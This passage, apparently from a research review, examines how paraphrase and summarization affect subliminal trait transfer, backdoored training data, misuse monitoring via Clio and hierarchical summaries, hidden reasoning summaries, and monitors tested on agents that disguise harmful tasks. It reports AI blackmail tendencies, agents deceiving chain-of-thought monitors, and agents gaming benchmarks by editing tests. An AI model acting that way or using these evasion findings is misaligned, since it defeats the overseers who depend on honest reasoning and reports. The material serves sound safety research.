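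Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to rare points in the lists where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when Schrodi's team left those points out of the training.

Subliminal learning is a natural test of rewriting because nobody intends to send a message or designs a code, unlike in the experiments with planted messages. The student picks up the signal just by training on the data. The teacher's instructions often do tell it to put its love of the animal into its answers, but Cloud and colleagues saw similar results with teachers that had learned the preference in training.

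Gisler and He found that a biased rewriter can add such a signal instead of erasing it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) confirms their result with a teacher that preferred tigers and paraphrased an ordinary set of instructions and answers.

### Why early results on paraphrasing differ

Rewording a list of numbers would change the data, so Schrodi and colleagues paraphrased the prompts and left the teacher's numbers alone. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that this worked well against subliminal learning. This may be because the student learns to connect the teacher's choices with the exact text that preceded them, and a paraphrased prompt weakens the connection.

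Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, used prose, so they could paraphrase the answers themselves. Their teacher, Gemma 3, gave short answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset, a public collection of 52,000, while under orders to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 search patterns for the target or that a judging model found suspicious. GPT-5.1-mini then paraphrased all the remaining answers. The table shows how often two student models named the target when asked for a favorite religion, leader or country:

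| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1, answers paraphrased | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, answers paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 44% | 66% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 60% | 78% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 8% | 59% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 44% | 36% | 52% |

Averaged over the eight pairs, paraphrasing lowered the rate from 58 to 36 percent, while a filter that knew both the target and the method of the attack lowered it only to 51 percent. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing marginal, which understates them. The increase for the United Kingdom may be due to chance, since each figure is based on about 50 questions. Still, students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher almost never named the targets, so a large part of the preference remained after paraphrasing.

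The difference in design probably explains much of the disagreement. Prose can hint at its author's sympathies even after filtering, while numbers have no content about owls. An earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, concedes that the same attack "isn't strictly subliminal." Asked for a metaphor for homework, the teacher that favored Catholicism offered a thorny crown. The one that favored New York kept proposing public transit as an answer to climate change. A faithful paraphrase has to keep these hints because they are part of the meaning, but it can remove hints in the wording, as when GPT-5.1-mini changed the British "bin liners" to "trash bags."

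Two other findings fit this explanation. The preference passed easily between models from different companies, which rarely happens with numbers. It was also strongest when the prompts were most open-ended, which gave the teacher the most freedom to choose what to say. With 5,000 very open-ended prompts, the student named Catholicism in more than half of its answers, compared with less than a fifth for moderately open-ended prompts.

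It is less clear how visible the hints are. A commenter on the earlier post gave Claude Opus 4.5 a thousand examples from each dataset, leaving out the most obvious ones. Claude identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. The commenter added that the preference seemed to transfer more strongly for the targets Claude missed. Draganov and colleagues say in *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* that they don't know exactly what carries the preference, only that it isn't just the phrasing or the answers related to the target.

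### A skill and a preference in the same data

Prasanna and colleagues used one experiment to measure the drawbacks of paraphrasing as well as what it removes. They considered a company that has a strong model it doesn't trust and a weaker one it does. The company wants to teach the trusted model the stronger model's skills without passing on any hidden misalignment.

The teacher was Qwen3-30B, which stood in for the untrusted model. The student was Llama 3.3 70B, which is larger but worse at math. The researchers instructed the teacher to love owls, wolves or elephants. For each training run, it wrote 16,000 answers, 60 percent to chat prompts from the Alpaca dataset and 40 percent to olympiad math problems. The researchers discarded answers that contained the animal's name or any of 20 related words, or that a judging model flagged. They needed the chat answers because the math answers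 alone didn't pass on much of the preference.

Llama, the student, also did the paraphrasing. It reworded either the prompts, the teacher's answers in chunks, or each whole answer in one pass. After training, the researchers asked the student for its favorite animal and gave it new math problems that the teacher could solve. These are the averages over the three animals:

| What Llama paraphrased | Student names the teacher's animal | Math accuracy |
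|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Answers, in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Answers, whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewording the prompts removed about a third of the preference without lowering accuracy, because the student still trained on the teacher's own solutions. Rewording the answers in chunks removed about two thirds of the preference and lowered accuracy by 4 points. Rewording whole answers lowered the preference by only 6 points more than rewording them in chunks, and it lowered accuracy by another 20 points.

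The most thorough rewrite also removes the skill because the student learns math from the way the teacher solves problems. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing overwrites some of the teacher's habits of reasoning. In this experiment, the student replaced them with its own, and it can't learn much from text that reasons the way it already does. A stronger rewriter might preserve more of the teacher's method, but a company with a stronger trusted model would have less need for the untrusted one.

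The problem was worse with long solutions. When Llama had to reword one in a single pass, the result was often much shorter than the original, in effect a summary, and the student couldn't learn from the missing steps. To prevent this, the researchers grouped paragraphs into chunks of a little over 1,400 characters and had Llama reword each chunk separately. Discarding paraphrases whose length had changed a lot, as Roger did in the first retraining test on Claude, might also have helped.

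The trade-off may come partly from treating all the answers alike. Most of the preference came from the chat answers and most of the skill from the math answers, so paraphrasing only the chat answers might have removed much of the preference and kept the skill. The researchers don't report trying this. A company trying to remove an unknown trait wouldn't know which data carried it, but open-ended answers would be a reasonable place to start.

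Two methods that don't involve rewriting did better. Training 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, reduced the preference to 2 percent and preserved the math gains. Inoculation prompting, which tells the student during training that it loves the animal and drops the instruction afterward, also worked without reducing accuracy. Unlike paraphrasing, though, it depends on knowing the trait. It worked well only when the instruction named the right animal, and writing such an instruction would be difficult for a form of misalignment that nobody has identified.

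### Poisoned and backdoored data

An attacker can also plant harmful examples in training data. Some attacks create a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a certain trigger appears in its input. Others use no trigger and teach the model to comply with harmful requests in general.

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested rewriting against both. They poisoned the training data of four small Llama and Qwen models with five existing backdoor attacks. In a separate test, they used 5,000 examples of which 2 percent were malicious and had no trigger. A single rewriter processed all the data before training. It was a model altered so that it doesn't refuse requests, so refusals are unlikely to explain the results. The table gives average attack success rates over the four models:

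| Treatment of the training data | Backdoor attacks | Harmful examples without a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 69.1% |
| Plain paraphrase | 41.0% | 61.9% |
| Rewrite with a safety instruction | 40.2% | 59.8% |
| Same instruction, plus similar harmless examples | 30.7% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrasing nearly halved the success of backdoor attacks but did little against attacks that used harmful examples without a trigger. It had no effect on the latter in the two Llama models. A backdoor depends on a trigger, and rewording can break the link between the trigger and the bad behavior. When an example shows a model helpfully answering a dangerous request, the model trained on it learns to comply from the example's meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves.

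The most effective method retrieves harmless examples similar to each training example and gives them to the rewriter. These steer the rewriter toward harmless text, so the method changes the meaning of malicious examples by design. Even with this method, the models complied with 31 percent of harmful requests after the attack that used no triggers, compared with 13 percent before any poisoning.

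Some triggers survive paraphrasing better than others. One known attack uses the name "OpenAI," which a good paraphrase would normally keep. Draganov and colleagues used no fixed trigger phrase in the training data. They had Gemma reword prompts while instructed to favor Reagan, then answer them while instructed to favor Catholicism. Student models trained on these prompts and answers named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and paraphrasing the answers did little to prevent this.

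Halloran and Bhatt found that rewriting training data caused almost no loss of general ability. They rewrote LIMA, a set of instructions and answers, and trained the four models on the rewritten version. With plain paraphrases, average scores on seven benchmarks ranged from 0.2 percent lower to 3.6 percent higher than with the originals. This is compatible with the loss that Prasanna and colleagues saw, because the benchmarks mostly test knowledge and common sense that the models already had, so the data contained little new skill that rewriting could damage.

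### From owls to harmful traits

An animal preference is a reasonable stand-in for a faint bias spread over thousands of examples, but a poor guide to how much of a harmful trait a paraphrase would remove. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that their student model may only have become more likely to produce a certain word, without acquiring anything like a preference.

Harmful behavior can spread through unrelated data too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained students on number lists from a teacher that cheated at a chess game it could win only by hacking. The students tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the same model without the training. But the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as from its text, and a student trained only on a rewriter's text wouldn't have those probabilities.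 In a backdoor experiment without them, the student needed millions of examples before it showed any effect.

The transfer of complex traits also seems to depend more on how closely the teacher and student models are related. In the other half of their study, Prasanna and colleagues used teachers that had 14 secret habits, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests, and were trained to deny them. When asked directly, the teachers admitted their habits 22 percent of the time on average. After training on the teachers' answers to ordinary questions, students that shared the teachers' base model admitted the habits 65 percent of the time, and a smaller Llama model did so 18 percent of the time. Prasanna and colleagues propose using such students to expose what a teacher conceals. A company that wanted this evidence would have a reason not to paraphrase the data.

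The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to train a small add-on instead of a whole model. But Feng and colleagues found that it also occurs when the whole model is retrained on enough data. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a fully retrained student did so 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 lists, both acquired a strong preference for cats. A trace that seems negligible after paraphrasing 16,000 answers might therefore matter in a much larger training run, although nobody has tested this with paraphrased data.

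Harmful traits have already spread in more realistic training. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post about Google's Gemini, traces a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test largely to the model that had supplied its training examples. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, produced a similar effect with public models. In such a test, a model from another family blackmailed about 5 percent of the time before training on answers from a version of Gemma 4 that almost always blackmailed, and 26 percent of the time afterward. Deleting the role-play prompts, about 4 percent of the data, made no difference, but having a third model answer them from scratch cut the rate to 8.7 percent. Fresh answers keep none of the teacher's wording or meaning, so a model trained only on them would learn nothing from the teacher.

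## Summaries for monitoring in deployed systems

The main difficulty in monitoring a deployed model is volume. Users of a popular chatbot send millions of messages a day, and a single exchange in which a model operates a computer can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. No team could read all of this, and reading even part of it intrudes on users' privacy.

Companies therefore rely heavily on classifiers, models that score each exchange for particular kinds of harm. When Anthropic released Claude's computer-use feature in October 2024, Sumers and colleagues saw two weaknesses in classifiers. They reduce each exchange to a number, which leaves little to compare across exchanges, and developers usually train them on harms already thought of.

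### Two levels of summary

At the first level of hierarchical summarization, a Claude model condenses a single exchange to a few hundred tokens. An exchange of 200,000 tokens might shrink to 300. The model is told to report what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. The team keeps the exact instructions secret to make the summarizer harder to attack.

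Hundreds of these summaries fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. At the second level, a model reads a batch of summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. In the report, the model breaks the activity into types, analyzes possible harms and cites representative exchanges.

The team added definitions and examples of several tiers of harm to the instructions, and the model assigns each report a tier so that people can decide which to read first. The summarizer therefore also acts as a classifier, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of categories, because it is also instructed to flag clearly harmful behavior that the definitions don't cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the team had not listed.

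A human reviewer starts with the report on the user. If it seems to describe a violation, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the others. The random sample is an important check because the model may cite the exchanges that best fit its conclusion. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

### A pattern in three hundred clicks

Suppose an account has 300 exchanges in a week. Two of the first-level summaries read:

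> The user asked Claude to check a banner link on a recipe site. Claude clicked it, and a mattress shop's page loaded.

> The user asked Claude to check a banner link on a weather site. Claude clicked it, and a mattress shop's page loaded.

A classifier might give each exchange a 3 percent chance of being harmful. The average over the account would also be 3 percent, the same as for someone who tests websites for a living. The second-level report has more to work with:

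> In 288 of 300 exchanges, Claude clicked a banner on a different website and reached the same mattress shop. The user calls this link testing but never asks about a fault. This may be click fraud. Exchanges 14, 97 and 203 are examples.

The pattern is visible only because the first summaries mentioned the mattress shop. If they had said "The user tested a link, and it worked," the account would have looked like routine testing, and the second summarizer couldn't have recovered the missing detail.

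Repetition gives some protection against omissions. If each summary had only a one in ten chance of naming the shop, about 29 of the 288 would still name it. But the same model writes every summary under the same instructions, so it may leave out the same kind of detail every time. A single serious act is also more likely to be missed than a repeated one. If the account had tried once to buy a dangerous chemical, only one first-level summary could have mentioned it, and the report might still have left it out to make room for the other 299 exchanges.

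### Anthropic's results

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared first-level summaries with the original exchanges, which included both real use and misuse staged by testers. They judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate enough, and 98 percent complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. These figures include summaries graded "Mostly," which allowed minor deficiencies, so the share without any error may be lower.

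The second level was harder to test because its reports contain more inference. Reviewers found the reports highly reliable, but they went back to the original exchanges when a report suggested a violation. This procedure is good at catching false alarms but not harm that a report left out. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the harm tiers matched reviewers' judgments, but they don't give the results.

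The monitoring showed that Claude regularly refused to break the usage rules. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behavior the team found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. Sumers and colleagues describe the method as early research and use it alongside ordinary classifiers.

### Clio

People can also spread abuse over many accounts, each of which looks normal. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic system that looks for patterns across users. A model first summarizes some aspect of each conversation, such as the task. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar lists. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description for the group. The system then sorts the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. Processing 100,000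 conversations cost an estimated $49.

Tamkin and colleagues checked the stages by hand on real conversations. They also generated almost 39,000 artificial ones with known topics and tested whether Clio assigned them to the right broad category:

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summary accurately describes the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Title accurately describes the group | 99% | 96% |
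| Artificial conversation assigned to the right category | 94% | 84% |

Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several subjects. The summarizer left out some of the requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones, which is better for monitoring than the reverse. The drop to 84 percent is less encouraging. Tamkin and colleagues attribute it partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which affected both the summaries and the artificial conversations. A model that has learned to avoid such subjects may describe them too vaguely for a reviewer, much as some paraphrasers refused to reword harmful prompts.

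In Clio, the loss of detail also protects privacy. The system instructs its models to omit identifying information, drops groups with too few users or conversations, and uses an auditing model to remove descriptions that still contain private details. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10 percent of the originals, 1.5 percent of the summaries and none of the group descriptions.

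When Anthropic looks for misuse, it turns off two of these protections, the minimum group size and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to accounts. In one case, Clio revealed many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Clio also found accounts reselling access to Claude. Some of the abuse it found used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

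Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues say it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a kind of behavior is absent.

### Later use

According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic was using hierarchical summarization by August 2025 to monitor potentially harmful hacking as well as computer use. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of behavior that may look like a violation only in aggregate. In a report on misuse of Claude, Anthropic says its investigators used Clio, hierarchical summarization and classifiers to detect and ban accounts, including one that ran a commercial influence operation. The report credits the three methods together, so outsiders can't tell what the summaries contributed.

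Anthropic has also used Clio for research. According to the *Clio* entry in an unofficial index to the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic drew on real usage patterns to write 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in a test of the model's preferences.

In 2026 Anthropic renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let three outside groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions that Claude answered for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only the resulting categories and counts. A badly worded question could produce misleading categories, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

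### How the descriptions exaggerate

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes several of these errors. If a question requires Claude to find a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one. Given a question about users' attitudes toward running, Claude may describe someone who wants book recommendations as disliking exercise. Anthropic discarded the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

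The descriptions also tend to "assume the worst." They may label sound legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence." This is partly because Clio's instructions slightly favor groups that clearly describe harmful behavior. As a result, a group's title can sound more serious than most of the conversations in it.

The rewritten loan summaries had the opposite bias, blurring the facts that justified a rejection. Exaggeration is usually the safer error when a person will check the originals, because it mainly wastes the reviewer's time, but it is a serious problem for anyone measuring how common a harm is. Anthropic advises against using the groups for this, and points out that Clio's published accuracy figures cover only descriptions of a conversation's topic. They don't measure how well Claude judges a user's emotions or its own behavior.

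### Can a summary leak what it was meant to hide?

Anthropic gave the results of the three studies to privacy researchers at Imperial College London before releasing them. In two weeks, with $1,000 of Claude credit, the researchers failed to identify any user. But they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

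Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) got a much worse result in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy of Clio on real conversations from a public dataset, mixed with artificial medical ones. Their attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and could add conversations to the data. The attacker recovered the medical history from up to 65 percent of the targeted conversations, with almost no wrong answers, and the auditing model failed to detect major leaks.

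Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but extremely difficult, because the attacker's conversations would have to be chosen at random from a huge amount of traffic, during a period that Anthropic announces only afterward, and then get past human review. Annamalai and colleagues found that fewer conversations were vulnerable when the dataset was larger. But they reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's design in advance, and that privacy then depends on how hard it is to add enough conversations. The Imperial College team worked only from finished results, so its failure to identify anyone doesn't rule out this attack.

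If text written by a user can make a summarizer reveal information it should withhold, similar text might also make it leave out misuse it should report. Annamalai and colleagues chose to attack Clio because it was the only well-documented system of its kind. Anthropic hasn't published the instructions for hierarchical summarization, so the lack of a similar attack on it is weak evidence that it would resist one.

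### Summaries of reasoning shown to users

A reviewer at Anthropic can go back from a summary to the original exchange, but users who read a summary of a model's reasoning usually can't see the original reasoning.

OpenAI began showing users summaries instead of the raw chain of thought in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. It wanted to monitor the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, and argued that this works only if the model isn't trained to make its thoughts acceptable to users. But it didn't want to show users the uncensored reasoning. The announcement, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, also gave user experience and "competitive advantage" as reasons for hiding it. In 2025, OpenAI made the summaries for o3-mini more detailed. According to Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025),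 the model reviews its raw reasoning, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas.

Google likewise gives developers who use Gemini "summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts." Some thoughts, such as those involving images, may have no text summary, according to *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese page of Google's developer guide.

Anthropic's policy has changed. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 said that a smaller model summarized the longest reasoning, about 5 percent of cases, and that users saw the rest in full. Later system cards dropped this statement. In the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, experienced users disagreed about whether they were reading Claude's reasoning or a summary of it. One argued that the text appeared too quickly to be a summary.

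Anthropic's current documentation page, *Thinking*, explains that no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes summaries of it, which can appear while Claude is still working. On most recent models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for it. They do receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which they send back so that Claude can continue from it. Some models may refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer if asked.

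Claude never sees the summary, so the summary can't disrupt a hidden code as a paraphraser placed inside a model's reasoning can. It changes only what people see, and it may make them less likely to notice a code, since a summarizer can turn strange or illegible reasoning into ordinary English.

### The case for withholding the original

Distillation is the most concrete reason for using summaries. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that unauthorized developers use thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's output, especially its reasoning, and train other models on it. Those models may acquire dangerous skills without Anthropic's safeguards. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had accused Chinese AI firms of such attempts and said it had disrupted them.

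Some independent evidence suggests that a summary is harder to learn from. In the distillation experiment with olympiad problems, the student learned much less math from solutions that another model had reworded as a whole and often shortened. That loss would help a company that wants to prevent copying, but a copier still has the model's answers, so summaries probably slow distillation more than they prevent it.

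OpenAI's argument about monitoring is at least as important for safety. If users saw everything a model wrote to itself, the developer would face pressure to make that text polite and inoffensive, and training a model to produce acceptable reasoning can teach it to hide unacceptable reasoning. Raw reasoning can also contain private information or dangerous instructions that the final answer leaves out. The software developer Ronacher regrets that companies usually hide the raw text, but adds that the reasoning of open models can be long and confusing, and considers this a good reason to keep it separate from what users normally see.

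### The case against

Hidden reasoning makes a model harder to build software with. Willison, who develops such software, objected to OpenAI's decision to hide reasoning because that work depends on understanding how a model handled a prompt. Developers in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* reported that some summaries came back empty. Max warned in *The summary isn’t the thinking* that showing OpenAI's summaries before an answer can make a system seem more transparent than it is.

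Protecting the hidden text also creates problems for developers. Anthropic now rejects requests to some of its models if the developer has changed earlier parts of a conversation that includes encrypted reasoning. Developers have legitimate reasons to make these changes, such as shortening a long conversation. They can choose to have the affected reasoning removed, but the model then continues without it and may produce much more text.

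The broader objection is that summaries limit outside oversight. Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that showing users a "sanitized summary" is more than a technical choice because it determines whether outside auditors can examine a model after its release. Someone who has only the summary can't check whether it left out a doubt, a mistake or a plan to cheat. They also can't repeat the retraining tests on Claude, which need thousands of original transcripts, or tell whether the reasoning is becoming less legible from one model to the next. Summarizing can also add errors to chains of thought that, as OpenAI warned in its system card for o1, might not be fully legible or faithful to the model's actual reasoning in the first place.

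The arguments about distillation and oversight concern different readers, so they conflict less than they seem to. A company could keep the raw text from the public and still show it to selected auditors under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could compare a random sample of summaries with the originals and publish how often the summaries left out something important. Publishing only this rate would provide little material for copying. Ordinary users could not use it to check a particular answer, but they could use it to judge how far to trust the summaries in general.

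### What a company's own reports can establish

Almost everything known about these summaries in deployed systems comes from the companies that use them. Their reports are good evidence that a method can work. For example, Anthropic's report of a network of accounts it found using Clio shows that summaries can reveal at least some coordinated abuse. Admissions that count against a company, such as Anthropic's account of exaggerated descriptions, also deserve some trust.

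Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that the company disrupted over eight months, in seven areas including hacking, fraud and surveillance. Such reports cover only the operations that someone noticed, so they can't show how much misuse the monitoring missed.

Companies would find it difficult to count the abusive accounts their monitors miss, even if they wanted to. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts are abusive. A monitor flags 60 accounts, and reviewers confirm that 54 of them are abusive. The company can report that 90 percent of its flags were correct, but 46 abusive accounts remain among the 99,940 that the monitor didn't flag. If reviewers read the full records of 1,000 of those accounts, chosen at random, they would find about 0.5 abusive accounts on average. They would probably find none, even though the monitor missed nearly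 half of the abusive accounts.

Outsiders also depend on companies to decide what to disclose and when to invite scrutiny. The Next Web noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can demand an outside audit of the company's reports but had not asked for one.

A more informative method is to stage a known amount of misuse and measure how much of it the monitor finds. Sumers and colleagues included staged misuse in the exchanges they used to check individual summaries, but they didn't publish what share of it the complete system caught.

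## Controlled tests of monitors that read summaries

Researchers have tested monitors on staged misbehavior, mostly by AI agents. Some of these tests compare monitors that read summaries with monitors that read the agents' actions and reasoning directly.

### Harmful tasks on a computer

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models control of an isolated computer and asked them to carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, finding private keys and changing a company's revenue figure. After each attempt, a program checked the computer to see whether the model had succeeded. GPT-5 completed the fewest tasks (42 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most (90 percent).

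Four models served as monitors. They judged the agent's work step by step, and a single suspicious step was enough to flag the whole task. In one version of the test, the monitor saw only the agent's actions. In the other, it also saw the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning. These are the shares of harmful tasks that each monitor caught, averaged over the nine agents:

| Monitor | With instruction and reasoning | Actions only |
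|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76% | 68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% | 58% |

Reasoning probably explains only part of the difference, because the harm is often explicit in the instruction. The two columns also cover different sets of tasks, since the second excludes tasks that an agent refused before doing anything.

Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's hierarchical summarization method on an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude Sonnet 4 monitor had caught 77 percent of the tasks when it read this agent's reasoning directly, and the Claude 3.7 monitor had caught 75 percent. Summarization raised both rates by "up to 13%" and helped the Claude Sonnet 4 monitor more. That monitor's rate rose to about 90 percent (seven more of the 52 tasks) if the 13 percent means percentage points, or about 87 percent (five more tasks)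 if it means a relative gain.

Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from summaries, but they compared only two monitors on one agent. Some of the gain may also have come from judging the task as a whole instead of step by step. More importantly, they report no false-alarm rate, and a monitor that called every task harmful would have scored 100 percent.

### Gathering evidence and losing it

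A summary can help a monitor by bringing together events that are far apart. Suppose an agent copies customer records into a temporary folder at step 40 and uploads the folder to an outside address at step 900. Each step could be routine, but a five-line summary that mentions both makes the connection obvious. Shortening the text helps too. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that monitors become less accurate as the amount of harmless material around a dangerous action grows.

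The benefit depends on the right details surviving. Suppose three levels of summary separate the record from the monitor, and each level keeps a decisive detail with probability 0.9. If the levels are independent, the detail reaches the monitor with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

About 27 percent of such details are lost, even though each level of summarizing looks reliable by itself. If a monitor needs three separate details to recognize an attack, it receives all three only 39 percent of the time (0.729³). If any one of five details is enough, it receives at least one 99.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.271⁵). A single plan carried out in parts is therefore much harder to catch through summaries than repeated abuse such as click fraud.

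Independence is a rough assumption. A detail prominent enough to survive one summary will probably survive the next, which would raise the figure, but higher-level summaries usually have less room for each event, which would lower it.

A summary can also include every event and still mislead if it adopts the agent's explanation of them. For example, it could describe the theft in the example above as "The agent backed up the customer records." The agent's explanation can also mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning directly. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to overheat a computer's processor to force a shutdown. A monitor flagged the harm when it saw only the commands, but classified the actions as a legitimate stress test when it also saw the reasoning.

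### Agents that disguise a harmful task

In *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested monitors against agents that deliberately gave innocent explanations. Four open models worked on 41 ordinary tasks, each paired with a hidden harmful one. The researchers prompted the models to make the harmful task look like a natural part of the ordinary one.

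They measured detection with AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful record a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 when it read the whole record:

| Tasks | What the monitor read | Ordinary attempts | Disguised attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | Actions only | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| SHADE-Arena | Actions and reasoning | 0.98 | 0.35 |
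| Computer use | Actions only | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Computer use | Actions and reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22 |

When the monitor read the agents' reasoning, its detection was nearly perfect for agents with no special help with concealment, but worse than guessing for agents that had such help. On the computer-use tasks, where the commands often exposed the harm, the monitor would have done much better if it had ignored what those agents wrote about the commands. A summarizer that relies on the same reasoning could repeat the agents' false account.

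The hierarchical monitor in this study, which summarized each segment of a record separately, detected disguised attempts better than the monitor that read the full record in one pass. But it also gave high scores to many innocent records, and its detection rate dropped sharply when Huang and colleagues limited false alarms to 5 percent. They add that this type of monitor can miss a plan spread over several harmless-looking steps.

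A monitor can rank records well and still catch few attacks. Suppose every harmful record scores 85, while 90 percent of innocent records score below 50 and the other 10 percent score 95. The AUC is 0.9, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful records also flags 10 percent of the innocent ones, so a monitor limited to a 5 percent false positive rate catches nothing. Exaggerated summaries, like some of Clio's descriptions, could cause this problem by making ordinary work sound alarming.

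The hierarchical monitor's advantage over the full-record monitor may come partly from the test's design. For each task, the researchers kept the successful run that the target monitor, which read the full record, had rated least suspicious. They apparently didn't choose runs to fool the hierarchical monitor, so it may have faced an easier test.

The hierarchical monitor also took 181 seconds and used 110,000 tokens, compared with 8 seconds and about 42,000 tokens for a single pass over the full record. Summarizing a record requires reading all of it, so summaries save little when the record is short enough for the monitor to read whole. They make more sense for records that don't fit in a context window, or when a person will read the result.

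### Hodoscope

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) use summaries to decide what a person should look at, and leave the verdict to that person. Their tool reduces each action to two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. For example, it might record that an agent read part of a source file to inspect the surrounding logic. The summarizer has to infer the motive and leave out file and library names, so that similar actions in different projects get similar summaries.

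Software then places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. The user supplies at least two groups of records, such as those of two models on the same benchmark. For each point on the map, Hodoscope measures how common one group's actions are there and subtracts the average for the other groups. Large positive values mark behavior distinctive of that group. A reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

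The researchers tested the tool on coding benchmarks where agents had found ways to cheat. In Commit0, agents rebuild code that the benchmark's designers have removed, and in SWE-bench they fix known software faults. In both, some agents had looked up the answer in the project's saved history. ImpossibleBench contains tasks that no agent can pass honestly, and some agents altered the tests instead. The table shows how many actions, on average, a reviewer would examine before reaching the first clear case of cheating:

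| Benchmark | Share of actions that were cheating | Random order | Hodoscope on raw actions | Hodoscope on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 91 | 8 | 4 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 29 | 31 | 3 |

Summaries made the most difference on SWE-bench. Without them, the map may have grouped actions by each project's vocabulary instead of by what the agents were doing. The summarizer's quality mattered little, since the older GPT-4o-mini, paired with an older model for placing summaries on the map, did about as well. Summarizing and mapping 11,855 actions cost about $35 with the default models.

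The Commit0 flaw was previously unknown. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed it, five models' scores fell, one from 50 to 19 percent. An ordinary monitor might have missed this kind of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent searching the saved history on SWE-bench, the model called the search "a routine investigation step." It recognized the problem only after they explained the trick.

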